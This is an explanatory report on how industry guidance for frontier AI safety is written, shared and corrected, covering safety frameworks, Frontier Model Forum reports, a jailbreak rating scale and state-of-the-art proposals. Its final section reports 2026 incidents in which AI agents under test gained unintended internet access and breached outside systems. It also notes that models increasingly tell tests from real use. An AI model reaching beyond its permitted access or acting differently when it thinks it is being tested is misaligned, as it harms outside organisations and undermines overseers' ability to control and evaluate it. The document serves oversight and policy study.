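# Industry guidance on frontier AI safety and the role of government in it

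## What is good practice guidance for frontier AI, and who writes it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Good practice guidance is written advice on how to carry out a safety task with such models, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or preventing a thief from copying the model. The advice draws on what competent organisations already do and is not binding by itself.

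Much of the good practice guidance for frontier AI comes from the companies that develop it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They write guidance separately and through a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Governments have asked for such guidance, and some have drafted their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, reports that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The report also says that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

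### Where the frontier lies

The definition of frontier AI determines which models a commitment covers. Read literally, two definitions from July 2023 excluded every model then available to the public. The White House obtained a set of commitments from seven companies that month. Where those commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than all those already released, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the joint launch statement by the FMF's four founders, used much the same wording.

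By October the UK government had moved to defining frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 kept that wording. The Frontier Model Forum has since adopted a broader definition so that more companies could take part. *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

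All of these definitions are relative, so a model stops counting as frontier once enough rivals overtake it, even though it can do as much harm as before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) instead defines frontier AI by danger, as highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. Company frameworks lean the same way in practice, because they use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

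### Five kinds of document that people confuse

People use "standard" and "commitment" for at least five different things, which differ in who can change them and what happens when a company ignores them.

A company's own policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, sets out what that company intends to do. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that such policies typically include conditions for halting development or deployment. Anthropic can change its policy without asking anyone outside the company. In 2023 it said that its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which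 took effect in July 2026, is the ninth version on record. Some revisions were small, but in Version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model even if a competitor had already gone ahead, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In a second post, thezvi concluded that a policy the company can change at any time ultimately depends on trust. A company that breaks its own policy answers only to its board and public opinion, unless a law makes the policy binding.

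A public commitment is a promise that several companies make together, usually in front of a government. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the best-known example, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is another. A signatory to the Seoul commitments may change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly. The commitments include no penalty or inspector, so a company that ignores them mainly risks its reputation.

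Good practice guidance instead describes how any competent developer carries out a task. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a technical report on frontier capability assessments. Developers use these assessments to find out whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with advanced cyberattacks, or act on its own in dangerous ways. The Forum presents the report as "a snapshot of current practices" and can revise it at any time. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the report, though an auditor or a customer might ask why.

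A consensus standard is a specification that a standards organisation adopts under open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. Two international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should manage its work on AI, whether frontier or not. National standards bodies vote on the text, so no single company can alter it, and revisions tend to take years. A company that ignores the standard cannot get a certificate of conformity, which matters only if a customer or regulator asks for one.

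A law is the only one of the five that a government can enforce. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Only the legislature can amend the law, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The same sentence, "test the model for dangerous capabilities before release", could stand in all five documents. What varies is who can delete it.

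### The main actors

The developers hold the models and the test results, and they employ many of the people who can interpret them. The FMF, their joint non-profit, works on safety practice and information-sharing. METR and a few other independent evaluators also test models, usually with access that the developer grants.

The British and American governments each run a body that tests AI models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British one in October 2023. It is now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and it evaluates frontier models and funds research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models and supports work on standards. Chris Fall resigned as its head after three months, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026.

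Standards organisations provide the procedure, and committees of experts, many of them from industry, write the content. ISO and IEC work internationally, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates standards work in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a specialised body with the working name SAFA. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and those providers can use a voluntary EU Code of Practice to show that they comply.

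### The founding steps, July 2023 to May 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies that ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists. There were eight, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives them in full. The companies promised to:

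- have insiders and outsiders attack their own models to find faults, a practice with the name red-teaming;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
- publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
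- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The details of the red-teaming commitment are still relevant. The companies agreed to pay attention to biological and cyber risks, to what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical equipment, and to whether a model can copy itself. They intended the commitments to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), similarly saw them as providing some accountability during the slow process of making binding rules.

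Under the information-sharing commitment, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum" for shared standards and best practices. Five days later, apparently in response, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF. The founders gave it four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers and others, and to support applications that address society's great problems. The FMF has since dropped the fourth. Its mandate today is best practice and support for standards, the science of safety, and information-sharing, with a focus on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats.

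Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents.

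In September 2023 the British technology secretary instead asked companies for their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October. The same day, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of nine processes that a good policy might contain. Six restated what many companies had accepted in July. The government added two, on monitoring for misuse and on auditing training data.

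The remaining process, responsible capability scaling, mattered most for what followed. A developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards for each one, assesses the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The UK Government suggested thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested setting lower buffer thresholds, so that a developer would not overshoot the serious ones before noticing, and notifying government when a model crosses a threshold and again before deployment. Officials called the list, which was not government policy, a potential menu and left companies to judge which items applied to them.

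Sixteen companies turned that option into a commitment at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was no longer only American. It included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and say how it meant to stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

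The signatories also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work and to publish their progress, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so two companies could both keep the promise while tolerating very different levels of danger. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

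### Should industry write first?

The case for industry-written guidance begins with who has the relevant knowledge. In October 2023 the UK government acknowledged, in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI safety. A legislator who wanted to prescribe the correct test that year would have had no settled practice to copy. Some of the relevant knowledge is also unsafe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes three tiers for the results of biological tests: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept within the company. A body without access to the results probably could not have worked out where to set the boundaries between tiers.

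Methods also change faster than statutes. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous capability it would once have caught. A law that fixed the older test would require developers to keep running it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Passing a law is also slow, at least in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that after the November 2026 elections, a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes, but that an override would be pretty hard. Anthropic, by comparison, revised its policy four times between April and July 2026.

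That speed has a drawback too, because a company that can improve a test in a month can also drop a promise in a month. Speed is a reason to keep the details of testing out of statutes, but it doesn't justify leaving out the duty to test, which changes slowly if at all.

The case against industry writing the guidance is that companies profit from lenient rules. A company may have to give up a release under a strict threshold but not under a vague one. Confino (2023) raised this suspicion on the day the FMF launched, in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*. The Forum states that it does not lobby, though it does send comments to government consultations, and it testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. It is funded by member fees, and its board comes from member companies. Four of the six directors in its latest annual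 report hold posts in policy or public affairs. This doesn't prove that the guidance is lenient, but it does mean that most of the people who oversee it have the job of representing their employers to governments.

Critics also doubt that the companies mean what they write. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety". This is an informed opinion more than a measurement, because the index rests on its reviewers' judgement and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

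Another objection is that guidance based on existing practice, even if every author is sincere, will rarely improve on the best of that practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on the assessors' criteria. That is three times the median score, so shared guidance could improve most companies' frameworks considerably, but nearly half of what the assessors looked for would still be missing.

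## How does one company's practice become shared guidance?

Shared guidance on frontier AI usually begins when one company publishes a practice and competitors copy it with changes. Someone outside the companies then compares the versions, an industry body writes up what they have in common, and officials borrow from the result when they draft codes and laws. The frontier safety framework has gone through all of these steps since 2023, although the steps overlapped and officials became involved well before the last one.

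### From one policy to twelve

METR, an organization outside the companies, introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. Its central rule was that once a model reaches a given level of capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place. Little more than a month later, when Anthropic had hardly had time to apply the rule, the UK government included a general version of it in its list of processes for companies, under the name "responsible capability scaling".

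Other developers kept the rule but changed its details. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for some capabilities, and during development as well for more dangerous ones. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, which roughly means a model working against its developers' intentions. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words, for flexibility, while xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, apparently covered three policies. The December 2025 edition covers twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The Seoul commitments, which four more companies joined later, probably explain much of the increase.

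The threshold for biological weapons is an example of how wording spreads between companies and into shared guidance. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared has a threshold for models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. OpenAI's equivalent refers to novices with a basic relevant technical background, and one of Microsoft's refers to a medium-skilled person with a scientific education. In May 2025, a Frontier Model Forum brief reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core biosafety threshold. The Forum's stock example of a threshold, in its first technical report, is nearly word for word the same as Anthropic's. The companies still disagree on details, including what they compare the model's help with.

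The Forum wrote up the common core first in short issue briefs and then in longer technical reports. The briefs included one on the components of a framework in November 2024 and one on thresholds in February 2025. For the biological briefs, the Forum held regular meetings of experts from inside and outside its member companies. The first technical report came out in April 2025, 19 months after Anthropic's policy, and three more had appeared by August. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) extended the series to a single area of risk. Every member's framework already named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum acknowledged that companies found it hard to set thresholds for them and test against those thresholds.

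Some of this material goes directly to government. In September 2024, the Forum published comments on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, about managing the misuse of powerful models. A year later, it commented on a NIST draft about a planned standard for testing. Legislators have also taken up the framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess capability thresholds, and the EU Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do.

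In November 2025 METR (2025) released a framework template that lets companies reuse this text. It is free for anyone to use, and METR assembled it mainly from the EU Code and secondarily from its own comparison and SB 53. A new developer could fill in the blanks and have something that resembles its competitors' policies. But METR warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the template were it not for the legal requirements.

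### What the twelve policies share

METR looked for nine elements in the policies and found only three in all twelve: safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Each of the other six is missing from at least one policy, as the table shows.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
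| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

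The elements found in every policy are also the least demanding. METR counts a policy as having accountability if the company says it intends to set up internal or external oversight. Four of the twelve companies have not promised to halt development, a commitment that could force them to give up their next product. The rarest element is drawing out everything a model can do during testing. The thresholds depend on this, because testers who miss a capability may report that a model is below a threshold when it isn't.

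Some of the gaps exist because companies write different kinds of document. Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, and do not focus only on catastrophe. The counts also show only whether an element is present, so a detailed threshold and a vague one count the same.

Five of the six companies represented on the Forum's board have all nine elements, and the sixth, Amazon, lacks only the conditions for halting development. The policies of the Forum's members therefore have much more in common than those of all twelve developers. An industry body that writes for the whole field can start from either set of shared practices. The policies have also changed since METR compared them. The Future of Life Institute reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines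 approached.

### What an engineer can do after reading the Forum's reports

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a sequence of steps that an engineer at a new developer can follow to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The engineer starts by comparing the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, that may be enough to judge it safe too. If it doesn't, the engineer asks experts what usually stops an attacker. If they say, for example, that novices lack practical laboratory skills, the engineer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. If the model appears to remove all such obstacles, the company can run a simulation in which novices attempt a stand-in for the main steps of an attack,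 some with the model and some without it. The difference in their success rates estimates how much the model helps. The Forum adds that real assessments are often less orderly, with several kinds of test running in parallel.

The Forum advises testers to choose benchmarks that correlate with broader ability, still separate strong models from weak ones, and give stable results when questions are reworded. It names two that were in common use at the time. LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research, and WMDP tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The Forum also tells testers to distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that cannot, because a tester who confuses the two will underestimate what the model could do once somebody got past the refusal.

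The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives similar practical detail on checking someone else's results. The Forum advises assessors with limited time to rerun the tests whose results were surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. Rerunning a test can reveal a programming mistake, or a result that depended on one phrasing of a prompt. Reviewing a test's design reveals other faults, such as a hacking exercise that measures skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real system. The Forum recommends reviewing the design early, while the developer can still change the test.

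The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards into five families. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access, or help governments and others prepare their own defences. According to the report, removing dangerous material from training data also removes material that vaccine researchers need, and a model may piece together the missing knowledge from harmless sources. Techniques that make a trained model "unlearn" something may also be reversible with modest effort. An engineer would learn from the report not to rely on data filtering alone, and to test each safeguard separately and together with the others. The report does not recommend a particular combination, and the Forum says that other approaches may be equally valid and that some of those it lists will not suit every model.

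The larger omission is a common threshold for acceptable risk. Each company sets thresholds in its own framework, and the Forum says that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how the company deploys the model and on the wider risk landscape. The Forum is just as unspecific about when to bring in outside assessors, advising companies to do so "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Two companies could follow the same reports carefully, get similar results and still make opposite decisions about release. The Forum describes its material on outside assessment as current practice and acknowledges that prescribed standards do not yet exist.

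### A rating scale for jailbreaks

The Forum moved faster with its second important piece of shared guidance, a scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Security teams already rank ordinary software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI companies used separate systems for jailbreaks, so one company might rate a jailbreak "severe" when another would rate it "moderate".

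In July 2026, when Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model available again worldwide, it published an early draft of a severity scale developed with its partners in the Glasswing programme. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the scale was meant to help companies and governments discuss the risk when users get around a model's restrictions. The Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and may well have helped write the framework, but the reporter could not confirm that.

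The Forum's scale deals with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools;
- how wide a range of attacks it makes possible;
- how little skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could discover it.

The four scores together measure severity and likelihood, and combine into a final rating from low to critical. The first score matters most and limits how much the others can change the rating, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new cannot rank as serious, however easy it is to find. The company still cannot ignore a flaw that scores zero, because ordinary security practice and the platform's own policies apply.

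The baseline for that first score changes as freely available tools improve. A jailbreak that once added a great deal will come to add nothing beyond those tools, and its score will fall even though the attack is no less harmful. A changing baseline makes sense for a team deciding which flaw to fix first, but it would mislead anyone using the scores to judge whether AI systems were becoming safer, unless each score came with a note of the baseline used.

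The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it before then. Anthropic's draft became an industry version in less than six months. Publishing early makes mistakes easy to correct, since nobody depends on the text yet, and gives outsiders a say before the companies have settled on an answer. With safety frameworks, by contrast, most of the public comparison came after companies had written their policies.

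### Weaknesses of building on existing practice

A clear strength of guidance that grows out of practice is that people can apply it. An official drafting a test from scratch would probably not have thought to distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it, or to ask for the exact prompts. But when many companies use a method, that shows only that they can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". A practice can therefore go through every step from one company's policy to law without anyone having measured how much harm it prevents.

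The method can also turn the lowest common practice into the norm. An editor who kept only what all twelve policies share would produce guidance with no capability thresholds and no conditions for stopping. Copying the policies' wording would also give an auditor little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a means of holding it to account, because their wording leaves so much to the company's discretion and puts off so many specifics.

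Neither outcome is inevitable, since an editor could collect the strongest version of each element instead of the most common one. That is harder for a body whose members must agree on the text, because every member would have to accept at least one rule it does not yet follow. The Forum partly avoids the problem by describing approaches its members use or have only considered, without ranking them.

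Another danger is that an unfinished method can spread before anyone has corrected it. One example is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the technique in 1965, and other hazardous industries followed. AI researchers have been adapting it since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added it to their frameworks, UK AISI is researching it, and the Forum lists it among the methods outside reviewers might use.

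*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contends that the AI version of the safety case has lost much of what made the original useful. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The AI versions concentrate on the moment of release, and often consist mainly of the claim that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, so the fact that test planes did not crash is only part of the argument for its safety.

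They also trace how one questionable idea spread from paper to paper. An influential early article on AI safety cases recommended reviewing a document called a risk case alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report cited the recommendation. Authorities in the older safety-case field, including the UK Ministry of Defence, had already considered and rejected risk cases.

Unlike an engine, which engineers specify in advance, a model develops many of its abilities only during training. But developers do choose the training data and methods, and Feakins and colleagues want those choices in the safety case. They work in the field whose methods they recommend, and they don't show that a thin safety case ever led a company to release a dangerous model. Still, the risk-case episode shows how a suggestion can gain authority through citation alone. Such a suggestion would be harder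 to withdraw once companies had built their procedures around it.

Finally, guidance compiled from existing practice cannot cover areas where no practice exists. According to METR, eleven of the twelve policies cover chemical or biological weapons in some form. Only six name automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of further models, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion. The Forum's reports similarly concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The report on safeguards leaves out safety culture and how companies govern risk internally, both of which affect whether staff use the safeguards properly.

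*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists unsolved problems and identifies who is best placed to work on each, including developers, regulators, standards bodies and independent evaluators. It deliberately offers no solutions. An industry body could use such a list to decide where to commission new work, which it could not do from a comparison of existing policies.

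### Who decides which practice is best?

These weaknesses matter more once a law refers to good practice. According to interface, a European think tank, very specific rules go out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means. The EU's solution was to require the "state of the art", which is meant to change as the field does. The EU Code of Practice applies this standard to some of the most important tasks, including testing models and working out how they could cause harm. Neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies who decides what the state of the art is. If nobody decides, the largest companies' current practice is likely to become the standard.

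Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which risk management measures count as state of the art. Their memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy non-profit. Their central claim is that companies' acceptance of a measure does not determine whether it qualifies. For the state of the art to mean more than best practice, a measure has to convince the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society. A university laboratory could therefore advance the state of the art with a method that no company uses yet, if the evidence stood up to peer review or others could reproduce the result.

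The memo sets three criteria based on EU legal precedent. A measure must be available, meaning a company could feasibly adopt it now. It must be proportionate, which the memo interprets as the best balance of effectiveness against burden, with more burdensome measures justified where the risk is high or uncertain. And it must be verifiable, so that someone outside the company can examine the claim that it works.

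The simulation with novices shows how the criteria might apply. Companies can already run such trials. A trial takes far more time and money than a benchmark, so it would be disproportionate for a weak model but probably not for one close to the threshold. Verification is harder because an outsider would need the protocol, the results and perhaps the model itself, and the company would have good reason to keep some of these secret. The memo allows partial disclosure where publishing a method would create a security risk or make the method less effective.

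The memo gives the main role in the procedure to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies. According to The Future Society's (2026) summary of the memo, the Office would monitor for gaps, such as a new risk that existing measures do not address. Anyone could then submit a measure with evidence, through a secure channel if necessary. The Office would assess it with help from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it, and announce whether the measure counted as state of the art. A public register would list the current measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

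This deals with several of the problems above. Monitoring for gaps makes someone responsible for looking for risks that no company manages, and a measure can come off a register when a better one is developed. A measure would not have to be common practice to count, so the slowest company could not hold back the rest.

The proposal depends on evidence that is still scarce. Nobody can judge whether a measure strikes the best balance of effectiveness and burden without knowing how effective it is. The memo sets out a procedure for settling disputes but asks the AI Office to issue guidance on how to evaluate effectiveness. Companies would also keep a practical advantage over the academics and civil society groups whom the memo invites to compete with them. Researchers need access to a frontier model to show that a new safeguard works on it, and in most cases only the developer can grant that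 access.

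## How does guidance get corrected after incidents?

Guidance based on practice improves only if companies change their practice after failures. Someone has to notice a failure, report it within the company and work out the cause. The company then has to warn competitors who may have the same weakness, and someone has to revise the shared guidance so that newcomers don't repeat the mistake.

This loop can break at any point. Staff may dismiss a warning, or a company may keep its analysis private for fear of lawsuits. Competitors may hear about an incident but not learn enough to check their own systems. Each company may fix its own problem while the shared guidance stays the same. In 2026 several developers had similar incidents within a few months, so it is possible to see where the loop broke.

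### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

Competitors can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or the effects of poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and who might be behind them;
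- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Only the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies take part in its information exchange. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a competitor's report to improve its tests or find weaknesses in its own systems, but not to make a better product.

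The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used this material to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't described a fault that a company fixed because of a report. It also hasn't published the number of reports, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the channel.

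Governments do not appear to receive the shared reports. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to do so. It presented its approach at a NIST workshop that month, so officials have heard how the system works. Members are also free to brief a government separately.

The agreement also covers some incidents more clearly than others. If an agent escaped from a test, a company could report the agent's hacking ability as a capability of concern. But the three categories mostly describe models, so they may not cover a badly configured test environment, which competitors would most need to know about. Firms that run tests for developers are not part of the agreement.

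### How long did the 2026 incidents stay hidden?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training got into outside organisations' computer systems, which nobody had meant them to reach. The table gives the dates for three cases. The dates for the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, come from OpenAI's technical report. The dates for the case involving Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) gives the dates for the Anthropic case.

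| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: earliest of three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | April |
| Company learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Company told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public learned who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| **From event to company learning** | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 85–114 days |
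| **From learning to telling the victim** | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| **From event to public** | 10 days | 97 days | 91–120 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts one more day between the breach and the notification, presumably because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened. Anthropic's delays are ranges because the company gave only the month of its earliest case. When Anthropic went public, it was still trying to reach one of the three victims.

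The table leaves out Meta and Google because confirmed dates were not available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Meta and Anthropic both admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their incidents months after they happened.

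### Where did the loop break?

In Anthropic's case, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incidents. The evidence had been in its records since April, but apparently nobody had looked for it. Once the company began reviewing 141,006 test sessions on 23 July, it identified all three incidents in about a day.

OpenAI had warnings about the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach. On 26 May, 46 days before the breach began, agents under test gained internet access they were not supposed to have, and an internal team noticed around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI found a serious compromise of its own systems on 5 July, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. It has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

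Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered its link to the attack partly by luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some exposed login details cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

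Reporting failed on both sides in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but waited another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard only after nine days. The Forum had warned in May that having a way to receive reports is not the same as having the capacity to act on them. The government apparently had no quick way to get the message from that inbox to the officials who needed to know.

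### Could earlier sharing have helped?

Anthropic's incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Neither company knew until July that the test machines had live internet access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). They therefore had nothing to share in April. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, the same day it informed the victims.

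Meta's and Google's cases reportedly involved the same outside testing firm. When one firm tests models for several developers, a configuration error can affect all of them, but one warning can also reach them all. Such a warning could have prevented incidents only in tests that had not yet run, though it could also have helped the companies learn sooner about incidents that had already happened.

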